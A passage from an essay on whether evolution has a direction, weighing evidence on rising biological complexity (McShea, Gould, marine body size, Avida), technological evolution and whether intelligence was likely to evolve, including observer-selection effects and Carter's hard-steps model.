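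Giulio Prisco, who has called himself an extropian since the 1990s, is more sympathetic to the cosmic language. In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (Turing Church, 2023), he agrees that we should align with the will of the universe. He also suspects that explaining how life and consciousness emerge will require new physics, perhaps very different from today's. If he is right, present-day thermodynamics is a poor guide to any will the universe may have.

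Critics still object more to the appeal to destiny than to the physics. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) accuses the movement of subordinating human dignity to a technological imperative "framed as inevitable", and summarizes the movement's message as "accelerate or die". That slogan fits poorly with inevitability, because it implies that people have a choice and could choose wrongly. It also appeals to their wish to survive, which does not depend on knowing any thermodynamics.

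## Complexity: whether it rises and what drives it

Thermodynamics does not settle whether life has become more complex, so researchers have to measure complexity in organisms. For a long time hardly any did, and the biologist Daniel McShea set out to change that. In *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, McShea (1996) observes that the case for a rise has always rested on a story in which single cells lead to simple invertebrates, then fish, then mammals and finally people. Lamarck, Darwin and Julian Huxley all accepted some version of it. But even if every step in the story is an increase, the story follows one line of descent among millions and leaves out the lineages that lost parts, as many parasites did.

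### What to count

People have measured complexity in at least four ways. The first is the number of types of parts, such as the kinds of cell in an animal. The second is the number of levels of nesting, as when cells make up organs and organs make up a body. The third is the length of the shortest full description of the thing. The fourth considers only the features that serve some function, as functional information does.

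Whether complexity has risen can depend on how it is measured. Suppose someone takes a car apart and scatters the pieces over a field. The number of types of parts stays the same. There are fewer levels of nesting, because the pistons are no longer inside an engine inside a car. The shortest description is longer, because it must record where each piece lies. Functional complexity drops to almost nothing, at least if the function is driving.

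McShea counts the different types of parts, or of interactions between parts, and ignores what they do. He accepts that, by this measure, a demolished car can be as complex as a working one. He also separates parts from interactions, and the number of types from the number of levels, which gives four kinds of complexity that can vary independently. A trilobite might have fewer types of parts than a human being but more interactions among them. In that case there would be no answer to which is more complex overall, just as a balloon can be larger than a cannonball by volume and smaller by mass.

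He leaves function out for two reasons. The first is that biologists often do not know whether a feature has a function (he mentions the five fingers of the hand), and a measure that depends on function cannot be applied until they do. The second, which matters more here, is that a measure based on what highly capable systems such as human beings have in common will almost inevitably place human beings near the top, so their position would not be a discovery. A measure fixed in advance allows for the possibility that we are not especially complex.

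Some single-celled organisms have far more DNA than human cells do, so Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, use only functional, non-repeated DNA as a substitute for description length. When they plot this quantity for major groups of organisms against each group's time of origin, it doubles about every 376 million years. They extend the line back to a single unit of DNA, arrive at 9.7 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the earth, and conclude that life began somewhere else.

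It seems at least as likely that the rate was different early on. Sharov and Gordon disagree, arguing that the first organisms lacked the molecular machinery for rapid evolution. But by their own figures the doubling time varies widely by lineage. It is 756 million years for bacteria and 1,080 million for archaea, another group of simple cells. They also extend the curve to language, books and computers, which shortens the doubling time to about 20 years, but that part of the curve no longer measures DNA.

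### Gould's drunkard

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that the maximum and average complexity of organisms could rise without anything pushing life toward greater complexity. He imagined a drunkard who leaves a bar and staggers along the pavement between the bar's wall and the gutter. Each stagger is as likely to take him toward the wall as toward the gutter, but he can't pass through the wall, so if he keeps going he always ends up in the gutter without having aimed for it.

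Life began close to a wall of this kind, because there is a limit to how simple an organism can be. Lineages that changed a great deal could only become more complex. Bacteria stayed near that limit, and Gould thought that by most reasonable standards they still dominate the earth.

In a simple example, 64 lineages all start at level 1, the lowest possible level of complexity. In each round, half of the lineages at each level move up one level and the other half move down one, except at level 1, where the other half stay there.

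| Round | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.19 |
| 6 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2.53 |

After six rounds the highest level has gone from 1 to 7 and the average has more than doubled, yet level 1 is still the most common. The whole rise in the average comes from the wall. Everywhere else the moves up and down cancel out, so in each round the average rises by half the share of lineages at level 1, and the rise slows as lineages leave the wall. In the long run the average distance from the wall grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so doubling that distance takes about four times as many rounds.

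That is very unlike exponential growth. But if each level stands for twice as many parts as the level below, the average number of *parts* grows by at least a quarter every round. This growth is exponential, even though the rule for moving up and down has not changed. So an exponential curve is not by itself evidence of a push.

Gould explained how complexity could have risen without a push, but finding out whether it did takes further evidence.

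### Passive and driven trends

McShea calls a trend passive if it comes from undirected spread away from a limit, and driven if most lineages have a bias toward increase. The example above becomes a driven trend if three quarters of the lineages at each level move up in every round instead of half. After three rounds the average is then 2.88, compared with 2.00 under the even rule. But the average under the even rule also passes 2.88 by round nine, so someone who saw only the average, and didn't know how fast lineages change, could not tell which rule produced it.

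McShea proposed three tests that use more than the average, one of which is to look at the minimum. A driven trend tends to carry the simplest lineages upward too, while a passive trend leaves some of them at the bottom. By this test the history of life as a whole looks passive, since bacteria are still here. But the test is not conclusive, because even with the biased rule, 7 of the 64 lineages are still at level 1 after three rounds, and a real bias might affect most lineages but not bacteria.

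A more direct test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts how many descendants became more complex and how many became less complex. The ancestors must be well above the minimum complexity. *Evolutionary Trends* explains that the descendants of a very simple ancestor will probably be more complex than it was whether the trend is passive or driven, so comparing them would not show which kind of trend it is.

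The remaining test uses skew, the lopsidedness of a distribution. Both kinds of trend can produce many simple species and a long tail of complex ones, so researchers distinguish them by examining a subgroup whose complexity is far above the lower limit. If the trend is passive, species in the subgroup should be spread fairly evenly on both sides of its average. If it is driven, the subgroup should also have a tail toward higher complexity, because the same bias acts on it. Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, developed this test into a method for splitting a single trend into driven and passive portions.

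Most real trends probably need this kind of split. A trend can also be passive at one scale and driven at another. For example, some groups might be biased toward larger size and others toward smaller size, while a lower limit on size raises the average across all the groups.

### Backbones, limbs and shells

McShea compared the backbones of ancestors and descendants, a convenient choice because the backbone is a series of similar parts. The vertebrae are much alike along the backbone in most fish but differ a great deal in mammals. The maximum complexity of vertebrate backbones has therefore risen over time, and the average almost certainly has too.

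To test for a bias, McShea measured individual vertebrae in six dimensions. The University Record's *Evolution may not mean more complexity, researcher says* reports that he compared about 30 modern mammals with their ancestors, and counted a lineage as more complex if its vertebrae had become more different from one another or more irregular in their arrangement. According to Discover's *Onward and Upward?*, the animals came from five groups (squirrels, ruminants, camels, whales and pangolins), and about 30 million years separated ancestor from descendant. Most pairs showed no significant change, and among the few that changed significantly, decreases were as common as increases.

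One would expect this from a passive trend. But the sample is small, and a weak bias could easily go unnoticed when most comparisons show no clear change.

*Mammal backbones shine a light on the evolution of complexity* describes a later study of fossils that tested seven hypotheses about how the mammalian backbone became complex. The data ruled out a steady, gradual increase and pointed to distinct steps, which may be linked to the evolution of a more active way of life. If so, selection did increase complexity, but only at certain times and for a particular reason.

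The University of Bath's *new study shows how mammals have evolved complexity over time* describes a much larger study, which used the backbones of 1,136 living species to estimate what their ancestors had been like. Increases in complexity significantly outnumbered decreases, which suggests a bias. But skew within subgroups accounted for only a quarter to a third of the total skew, so the researchers concluded that the trend was mostly passive with a driven component. The estimates warrant some caution, because ancestors reconstructed only from living species are least reliable when there has been a trend.

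Other body parts also give mixed results. In free-living aquatic arthropods, the group that includes crabs and trilobites, the number of types of limb pairs rose over roughly the first half of the Phanerozoic, the last 540 million years or so, in which animal fossils are common, and then levelled off. In ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid that had coiled shells, the lines where the inner walls met the shell became more intricate over about the first half of the group's history, after which the maximum levelled off and the average fell slightly. The share of coral genera that live in colonies has gone down. For animals as a whole, McShea found good evidence of only one trend, a rise in the number of types of parts, and only early in the Phanerozoic. He warned that even the better studies mostly covered cases where someone already expected an increase.

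### Body size as a test of driven change

The largest body of data on passive and driven trends concerns the size of marine animals. Size is far easier to measure in fossils than complexity, but the two are different, since a big jellyfish need not have more kinds of cell than a small one.

Heim, Knope and colleagues (2014), in *A Driven Trend Toward Larger Size in the Evolution of Marine Animals*, compared the fossil record with three computer models. In the first, descendants were as likely to be smaller than their ancestors as larger, and size had no limits. The second added a minimum size. In the third, descendants were more likely to be larger, and this model best fitted the changes in maximum, average and minimum size. The researchers suggested several possible causes for the bias toward larger size, including more oxygen in shallow seas, more nutritious food at the bottom of the food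 chain, and competition with other animals.

*Cope's Rule in the Evolution of Marine Animals* (Heim, Knope and colleagues, 2015) uses data on 17,208 genera and reports that the average body volume of marine animals has increased 150-fold since the Cambrian period. The maximum volume increased more than 100,000-fold, while the minimum fell by less than a factor of ten. Stanford News (2015) compares the increase in the average to going from a sea urchin about two inches long to one nearly a foot long.

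They concluded that undirected drift from a small starting size could not explain the increase. But they found that most of it had come from some classes of animals diversifying more than others, rather than from persistent selection for larger size within populations. Similarly, a city's average height can rise because tall families have more children, even if no child grows taller than its parents. Such a trend reflects a bias in which groups multiply, so it is neither passive nor driven in the sense of a bias within most lineages.

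*Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small* points out that the data had to leave out many of the tiny animals that live between grains of sediment. This is a reasonable worry because the trend in minimum size is part of the evidence. The pattern is also not universal. *Cephalopod body size and macroecology through deep time* finds that only two of four cephalopod groups followed the rule of increasing size, and *Turtle body size evolution is determined by lineage‐specific specializations* finds no directional trend in turtles.

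### Digital organisms

In a computer, researchers can observe every generation of evolving programs and measure their complexity exactly, or nearly so. For *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000) used Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves and compete for processor time. Each of the 3,600 programs had 100 instructions, drawn from a set of 28, and one in every hundred instructions was miscopied. Programs that evolved the ability to do certain calculations got more processor time, so they reproduced faster.

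Adami and colleagues define complexity as the amount of information that a program's instructions contain about its environment. They estimate it by asking how freely the instruction at each position can vary without harming the program. A position counts as 1 if only one instruction works there and as 0 if any instruction would do. In symbols,

C = ℓ − Σ H(i),

where ℓ is the number of positions and H(i), which runs from 0 to 1, is the variability at position i. In one transition that took about 200 generations, a new ability appeared and complexity rose from about 49 instructions to 55.

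They argue that complexity measured in this way cannot fall in a large population that reproduces without sex in a fixed environment, provided each program's success depends only on its own instructions. Selection removes mutations that damage useful instructions and spreads mutations that create new ones. Simple environments produce only simple programs, and if the environment changes, programs lose the instructions that are no longer meaningful.

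This is good evidence for a mechanism that can bias a lineage toward greater complexity. But complexity in these runs could not exceed 100, the length of the programs, and the experimenters chose which calculations to reward. Adami and colleagues also think a complex genome will inevitably produce a structurally complex organism, whereas McShea would treat that as something to test.

A more technical objection is that counting the DNA positions selection preserves can overstate the information it has created. In *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) consider a model in which the effect of every position depends on all the others. A population whose DNA has five million positions starts from a random sequence and gets stuck after about 17 improvements, because any further single change would reduce fitness. Selection now preserves every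 position, so the count gives ten million bits of information, yet nearly all of the sequence is still random and unaltered by selection. Positions in real DNA also interact, though less extremely.

Adami and colleagues had partly allowed for interactions by testing programs with up to eight changes, which lowered the estimated gain from 6.4 instructions to 5.7. This still samples only programs close to the existing one, so it would miss equally good programs that are very different.

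### A recent model with two modes

Butterworth, Rogers and Wills (2026) combine structural and functional measures of complexity in *Evolutionary path dependence of semantic complexity*. They use "syntactic complexity" for all of an organism's structure and "semantic complexity" for the part that affects fitness.

Their example is an animal with five pairs of legs that has to move, gather food and eat. Each pair has one unit of ability to divide among these tasks. Moving and eating depend on the average over all five pairs, but gathering depends only on the best pair. The animal's fitness equals its performance at whichever task it does worst.

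At first all the pairs have to be identical, so the best they can do is to divide their ability equally, and fitness is 1/3. Then a mutation lets the front pair differ from the rest. If the front pair takes over the gathering, the others can concentrate on moving and eating, and fitness can reach 5/11, or about 0.45. This is as high as it can go. If instead the four rear pairs do the gathering, fitness gets stuck at 5/14, or about 0.36, until another mutation separates one of the rear pairs from the others. (These values follow from the rules of the model.)

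While further differences between the legs can still raise fitness, the lineage is in what Butterworth and colleagues call the driven mode, and semantic and syntactic complexity increase together. Once fitness reaches its maximum, the lineage enters a nearly neutral "entropic" mode. The legs can keep diverging as long as the tasks still get done, and because there are more ways to be different than alike, syntactic complexity tends to drift upward without any benefit. A lineage that evolved in the wrong direction early on may end up more complex than one that didn't, without being any fitter.

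The model contains no fossil data. It assumes that extra complexity is only a slight disadvantage, and that legs can start to vary independently without side effects. Still, it shows that the same animal can be under selection for complexity at one time and drift toward it at another. Counting leg types would not reveal which was happening. Butterworth and colleagues also point out that complexity does not guarantee survival. The ammonoids, with their elaborate shells, died out at the end of the Cretaceous, while the simpler nautiloids survived.

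### Two arguments for a general tendency

In *Biology's First Law* (2010), McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed the zero-force evolutionary law. It holds that wherever there is variation and heredity, diversity and complexity will increase on average unless selection or some constraint prevents it. They illustrate this with a new picket fence, whose pickets start out the same but grow more different over the years as one rusts and another gets a dent.

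Two identical legs can become different lengths without selection favouring the difference. If each leg becomes one unit longer or shorter at random in every generation, the average squared difference between their lengths grows by two per generation. After 50 generations it is 100, so the legs typically differ by about ten units.

However, selection and constraints are seldom absent. An animal whose left and right legs differed in length would probably walk badly, so selection keeps them alike. Complexity could therefore fall even if the law is true, just as a balloon can rise while gravity acts on it. The law also resembles Gould's wall in that identical parts cannot become more alike. Once two legs differ a good deal, the next change is as likely to reduce the difference as to increase it, although with many parts increases are more common. The complexity the law predicts is only difference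 among parts. A rusty, dented fence has more of it than a new one, which is not the kind of rise transhumanists have in mind.

The other argument appeals to what John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called the major transitions in evolution, in which things that once reproduced separately came to reproduce as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells combined to form the complex cells of animals and plants, cells formed bodies, and some animals formed colonies. McShea regards the early rise in the number of nested levels as uncontroversial. These changes are hard to undo. The mitochondria in our cells, for example, descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer live alone. If lineages can gain a level but find it nearly impossible to lose one, evolution is biased toward more levels.

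This is probably the best case for a general tendency, but it rests on few transitions. All known complex cells seem to descend from a single successful merger, and most lineages of bacteria and archaea have never undergone anything similar. Transitions can also sometimes be reversed, since yeasts are single-celled but had multicellular ancestors. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith themselves saw no theoretical reason why lineages should become more complex with time.

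### A bias is not a goal

If future research found a strong bias toward complexity in most lineages, the trend would be driven, but that would not imply that evolution has a goal.

In the version of the 64 lineages with a bias, three quarters move up in each round and one quarter move down, so a lineage away from the lower limit rises by half a level per round on average. Suppose a disaster knocks one lineage down from level 20 to level 10. Its expected rise in the next round is still half a level, so its expected level remains ten below what it would otherwise have been. A process controlled by feedback toward level 30 would respond to the larger gap, and it would stop at 30. The biased lineage has no target, so it continues past level 30 at the same average rate.

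A bias also lasts only as long as its causes do. If marine animals evolved larger bodies because oxygen levels were rising, for example, the bias might disappear when oxygen stopped rising.

### Does this apply to technology?

Inventors, unlike mutations, are guided by goals, but this does not settle whether technology as a whole moves in one direction.

The historian George Basalla argued in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988) that technological evolution does not imply a goal. He compared the variety of artefacts to the variety of living things and explained it by the modification of earlier artefacts and selection among the results. Barbed wire, for example, was partly modelled on thorny hedges. He rejected the idea that inventions simply answer needs. There was no shortage of horses when people invented the car, and for its first years it was mostly a toy for the rich. Selection could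 also go against the device we consider more advanced. In the Middle East, people gave up wheeled transport for many centuries because camels carried goods more cheaply.

Basalla accepted claims of technological progress only when they concerned a stated goal within a limited period and culture. If the goal is speed, ships crossing the Atlantic made progress between 1800 and 1900, but he saw no overall progress of technology by which to rank the camel and the cart.

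The economist W. Brian Arthur's account in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) sounds much more directional. He holds that every new technology combines existing ones and can become a component of later ones. A jet engine contains compressors, turbines and fuel systems, and is itself part of an aeroplane. The number of possible combinations grows very fast as components are added. Ten components can form 1,013 different sets of two or more, and 20 can form 1,048,555. Most of these would be useless, but even if only a tiny fraction work, each one that does gives people another component to build with.

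Of the measures of complexity, nesting fits Arthur's account best, since a device made of other devices usually has at least one more level than they do. His account also gives a reason why designs tend to become more complex, which is that engineers improve them by adding parts that get around their limits. But Arthur noted that a simpler design may then replace a complex one, as the early jet engine replaced piston engines that had become extremely complicated. Engineers then add parts to the new design, so the number of parts repeatedly climbs and then drops.

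Arthur explains why the stock of technologies tends to grow and why some of them become deeply nested. Basalla denies that this growth amounts to progress by a single standard. Someone could accept both accounts and say that technology becomes more complex, in at least one sense, without getting better overall.

McShea's tests are harder to apply to technology. Minimum complexity has hardly risen, since people still use needles, string and hammers, and that looks like a passive trend. But comparing ancestors with descendants requires knowing which device descended from which, and a smartphone descends from telephones, cameras, computers and radios. The increase in complexity could look enormous or modest, depending on which ancestor one chooses.

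Arthur and Wolfgang Polak also simulated the process in a 2006 paper. Their program began with one simple logic circuit and combined circuits at random. It kept any combination that met one of a list of needs, and could then use it as a component. Complicated circuits appeared, including some that could add numbers, but only after simpler circuits had met simpler needs. As with Kurzweil's investing programs, the programmers set the direction by choosing what to reward, in this case meeting the listed needs. In an economy, nobody writes the whole list. People add to it over time, often because of earlier inventions, as when cars created a need for petrol stations and traffic lights.

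## Intelligence as an outcome of evolution

Life could become more complex without becoming more intelligent. An orchid, for example, is very complex but cannot work out how to open a box. Transhumanists mostly care about intelligence, and the usual definitions of intelligence, unlike most measures of complexity, refer to goals. A claim that evolution produces intelligence is therefore also a claim about goals, and it again matters whose goals they are.

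### The goal in the definition

In *Universal Intelligence*, AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed what psychologists' definitions had in common into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them. Legg and Hutter include goals because nobody could observe the intelligence of an agent that had none, and that intelligence would make no practical difference.

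They turn the sentence into a formula by letting the environment reward the agent, much as an experimenter rewards a rat with food:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here Υ is the intelligence of the agent π, and V is the total reward π can expect in the environment μ. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward has a limit. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20.

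*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity used to justify how those environments are weighted. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) states that the definition is only theoretical and cannot be used directly to test real agents. Animals therefore have no scores under this definition, and claims about how intelligence has changed over the history of life rely on substitutes such as brain size.

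The formula has no term for how the agent came to exist. Natural selection can produce animals that pursue goals without pursuing any itself. It also does not always favour intelligence. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

An animal's goals are easily confused with a goal of evolution. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes Kurzweil's definition of intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil asked whether evolution itself was intelligent and concluded that its intelligence was barely above zero because it was so slow. But even a score that low requires a goal to measure success against, and he had not shown that evolution has one.

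The word "adapt" can also make evolution sound goal-directed, because it describes both learning and natural selection. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), the researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. A crow adapts by learning, which can help it get something it wants. A population of bacteria adapts to a drug because the susceptible ones die, a process that requires no desire.

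Radovan, in *On Technology and Evolution*, says that evolution has no will, plan or aim. Yet he describes the machines in Kurzweil's forecast as new "carriers" of evolution, which makes evolution sound like a task passed from one carrier to the next. He is more careful about intelligence, complaining that people who predict immensely intelligent machines seldom say what intelligence is. He thinks that only a being with feelings and desires can have authentic intelligence. If he is right, the goals belong even more clearly to the agent.

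### Crows, octopuses and the case for a tendency

Evolution could have a tendency to produce intelligence without having it as a goal. Kurzweil counts intelligence among the things that evolution increases, and Moravec pointed out that it has evolved several times. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote him from 1976 comparing it with flight, which birds, bats and insects had achieved long before people did. Moravec concluded that engineers could soon build intelligence too. But his evidence also bears on evolution, since a trait that has evolved several times, a pattern biologists call convergence, is less likely to be a fluke.

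The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles have, and they can remember, signal to each other visually and use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and pass the mirror test for self-recognition.

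The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris collected many other examples of convergence in *Life's Solution* (2003), such as sabre teeth, which evolved both in relatives of the marsupials and in cats. He argued that most problems in biology have only a few good solutions, so lineages repeatedly evolve the same ones, and that something like human intelligence was therefore very likely to appear once life had begun.

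### The case against

Stephen Jay Gould had argued the opposite in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He imagined rewinding the history of life to the Cambrian period and letting it run again. Many of the animals in the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed of that age, belonged to groups that later died out, and Gould thought an observer at the time could not have predicted which groups would survive. If the small relatives of our ancestors had also died out, there would have been no vertebrates, and he doubted that anything like human intelligence would have appeared. Conway Morris, who had described some of these fossils himself, drew the opposite conclusion from them.

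Nobody can rerun the history of life to test Gould's argument, which is stronger for our own lineage than for intelligence in general. Without vertebrates there would be no people, but other intelligent animals, such as octopuses, might still have evolved.

Ernst Mayr objected that intelligence is rare even among surviving lineages. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, quotes Mayr's exchange with the astronomer Carl Sagan, who claimed that, other things being equal, it is better to be smart than stupid, and that the fossil record shows an overall trend toward intelligence. Mayr replied that bacteria, fungi and plants never became smart. Of the more than 28 major groups of animals, only the chordates did, and perhaps the cephalopods. High intelligence appeared in one small subdivision of the primates, and only its members have built radio telescopes.

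Sagan answered Mayr that microbes are our ancestors, so they did evolve intelligence. Lineweaver points out that Mayr meant the microbes whose lineages split from ours, and bacteria have kept evolving for about three billion years without becoming intelligent.

Mayr's count refutes the idea that intelligence is good for every organism. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a mushroom would gain little from having a brain. But a defender of a tendency toward intelligence can restrict the claim to mobile animals with nervous systems, so that mushrooms are not counterexamples.

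Lineweaver criticises the best-known evidence for a trend among such animals, a chart by Harry Jerison of brain weight relative to body weight over the past 200 million years. The line leading to humans climbs steeply, and Lineweaver argues that this was inevitable because people chose a trait in which they are extreme and traced it back through their own ancestors. The same method applied to relative nose length would produce a similar chart with elephants at the top. In most other lineages, noses have stayed about the same size, and most brains have too. Jerison's chart also makes increases look common by giving dolphins their own line while representing thousands of species of early mammals with a single flat line.

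He grants that relative brain size also rose in birds, dolphins, hoofed mammals and carnivores after they separated from our lineage. But he denies that these increases were independent, because the animals had inherited heads, small brains and many of the genes that control brain growth. He makes the same point about eyes, since the lineages that developed them had evolved separately for only about 12 per cent of the history of life.

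This is a good reason not to expect the same pattern on other planets, where life would start with different equipment. It is a weaker objection to the claim that there is such a tendency on earth, since the shared equipment may be what makes larger brains likely to evolve here.

A large brain may also be of little use for technology. Dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years, but they live in water and have no hands. Lineweaver therefore thinks it unreasonable to define intelligence so narrowly that only humans have it on Earth and then expect to find it elsewhere. His doubt is fair, but a trait known in only one species may still appear in others, just as flight appeared in insects when no animal had flown before.

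### Why our own existence is poor evidence

Any species that asks how likely intelligence was to evolve will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rare it is elsewhere. Because of this observer selection effect, the human case is much weaker evidence about that likelihood than it seems.

Suppose intelligence evolves either on 90 per cent of planets with life or on one in a million, and the two hypotheses seem equally likely at first. Suppose also that there are enough planets for it to evolve somewhere either way. Finding intelligence on a randomly chosen planet with life would shift the odds to 900,000 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis. Finding it on earth leaves the odds even, because we did not choose the earth at random. Intelligent observers are certain to find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, whichever hypothesis is true.

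Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts this with the sonar of bats and dolphins. A civilisation can arise on a planet where no animal has sonar. If sonar evolves on either 90 per cent or 1 per cent of planets with civilisations, finding it on Earth favours the higher figure by a factor of 90.

This reasoning follows what Shulman and Bostrom call the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which observers should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers of some kind, such as evolved intelligent beings. Under a rival principle, the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. In the example, the easy hypothesis gives 900,000 times as many planets with observers, so the odds go back to 900,000 to 1.

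Self-indication can outweigh almost any evidence. Shulman and Bostrom consider the hypothesis that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces human-level intelligence. Even if the other evidence favoured this hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted self-indication should still be almost certain that it was false. The principle also implies that if there is any chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, it certainly does. Many people find it hard to accept such conclusions without empirical evidence, but there is no agreed way to decide which principle is right.

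Under the self-sampling assumption, convergent evolution is better evidence of how easily intelligence evolves than human existence is. Observers will always find intelligence among their own ancestors, even if it rarely evolves. They could exist without clever octopuses or crows, so these animals are evidence against the idea that it is extraordinarily hard for a fairly clever animal to evolve from animals with the simplest nervous systems.

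Shulman and Bostrom leave two other possibilities open. They treat nervous systems as having evolved only once, and the common ancestor of all these animals may by chance have had an unusually good one. That advantage need not be obvious in its descendants. Animals with very different eyes, for example, all use light-sensitive proteins of a kind their common ancestor already had. A crow's brain may also work in a way that cannot be extended to human tasks, much as a chess program can beat people at chess but do nothing else.

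The step from the intelligence of a crow or elephant to that of a human is known to have happened only once, but this is weak evidence that the step is hard. Humans have become the dominant tool-users, and all their closest relatives in the human line are extinct. If the first species to become dominant in this way usually prevents others from doing the same, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even if the step is easy.

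Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken Moravec's argument but do not refute it. The argument still depends on the premise that engineers can find what natural selection found, and we cannot establish that premise from the history of animals.

### Carter's hard steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of human evolution to argue that intelligence is rare. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out his argument before criticising it. Humans appeared when the earth was about 4.6 billion years old, and the sun's stable life lasts about 10 billion years. Carter assumed that the pace of evolution is independent of the sun's life. It would then be a coincidence if the average time evolution needs to produce intelligence were similar to the sun's life, rather than far shorter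 or far longer. If it were far shorter, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger earth. Carter concluded that it is far longer, so most planets run out of time before intelligence evolves, and observers exist only on the few where it happened to evolve soon enough.

He explained the long average by "hard steps", changes that intelligence requires but that usually take longer than the available time T. If there are n hard steps, the chance of completing them all by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that finish within T, the fraction that finish by t is therefore about (t/T)ⁿ, and the average finishing time is about n/(n+1) of T.

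Carter at first proposed one or two hard steps, because humans appeared about halfway through the sun's life. Later estimates gave the earth about another billion habitable years, which makes the total habitable period, T, about 5.6 billion years. On planets where intelligence evolves within that period, it would appear after 2.8 billion years on average if there were one hard step and after 4.7 billion if there were five, which is close to when it appeared on earth. With seven, according to Shulman and Bostrom, only 21 per cent of these planets would produce it as early as the earth did. Hundreds of hard steps would be very difficult to reconcile with so much time remaining.

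The economist Robin Hanson compared this to picking five locks by trial and error within an hour, and hearing only about the successful attempts. The three hardest locks would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but in the successful attempts each takes about a quarter of an hour. A lock that normally took a million years would also take about that long.

This matters for directional accounts because a series of extremely improbable accidents leading to humans would look much like a steady tendency to the people who came at the end of it. The five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest.

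### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. In their view, humans evolved late because the earth took a long time to become habitable for them.

Mills and colleagues use oxygen as their main example. Early microbes released it as waste, but the air contained almost none for about the first half of the earth's history, and oxygen reached roughly modern levels only about 400 million years ago. From the highest places where people live permanently, they estimate that humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's level. The air has therefore reliably suited people for only about the last 9 per cent of the earth's history. Complex cells and animals also needed oxygen, though much less.

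They also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once because they were improbable. The first lineage to make a change may have outcompeted later ones or destroyed the conditions the change required. Other lineages may have made the same change and died out without leaving a trace. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had turned free-living photosynthetic bacteria into permanent parts of themselves only once, in the ancestors of algae and plants. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out long ago, we would probably never have learned of them.

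Mills and colleagues do not claim that they have refuted Carter or that *Homo sapiens* in particular was inevitable. More oxygen removes an obstacle to large animals but does not explain why any of them became intelligent. Their account also leaves a version of Carter's coincidence, since the air took a large part of the planet's habitable lifetime to become breathable when it might have taken a hundredth as long or a hundred times as long. They argue that the rise of oxygen may have been only a matter of time once photosynthesis had evolved. But they concede that if the rise was improbable, there would still be hard steps, in geology instead of biology.

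Astronomers may be able to test this by studying the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets, but they should be rare if photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen was a hard step.

### What kind of direction this leaves

Even if astronomers found oxygen and signs of technology on most such planets, they would have found a tendency toward intelligence, not a goal. Microbes filled the earth's air with oxygen, for example, but they did not do so in order that animals could breathe it.

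The most intelligent animals alive today are certainly more intelligent than any that lived 600 million years ago. But as with complexity, this rise could be passive, since nervous systems began very simple. A fair test for a bias toward intelligence would have to include lineages that nobody picked for their large brains. Any such bias would probably vary with circumstances. Shulman and Bostrom note that intelligence can use extra energy and slow an animal's growth, and that learning is less useful where animals tend to die young.

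The step from clever animals to ones that can build radio telescopes is the hardest to judge, because there is only one example of it. Crows and octopuses suggest that fairly clever animals may be common wherever nervous systems have evolved, but it could still be true that hardly any of them, anywhere in the universe, ever develop such technology.

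## Acceleration: from milestone charts to a claimed law

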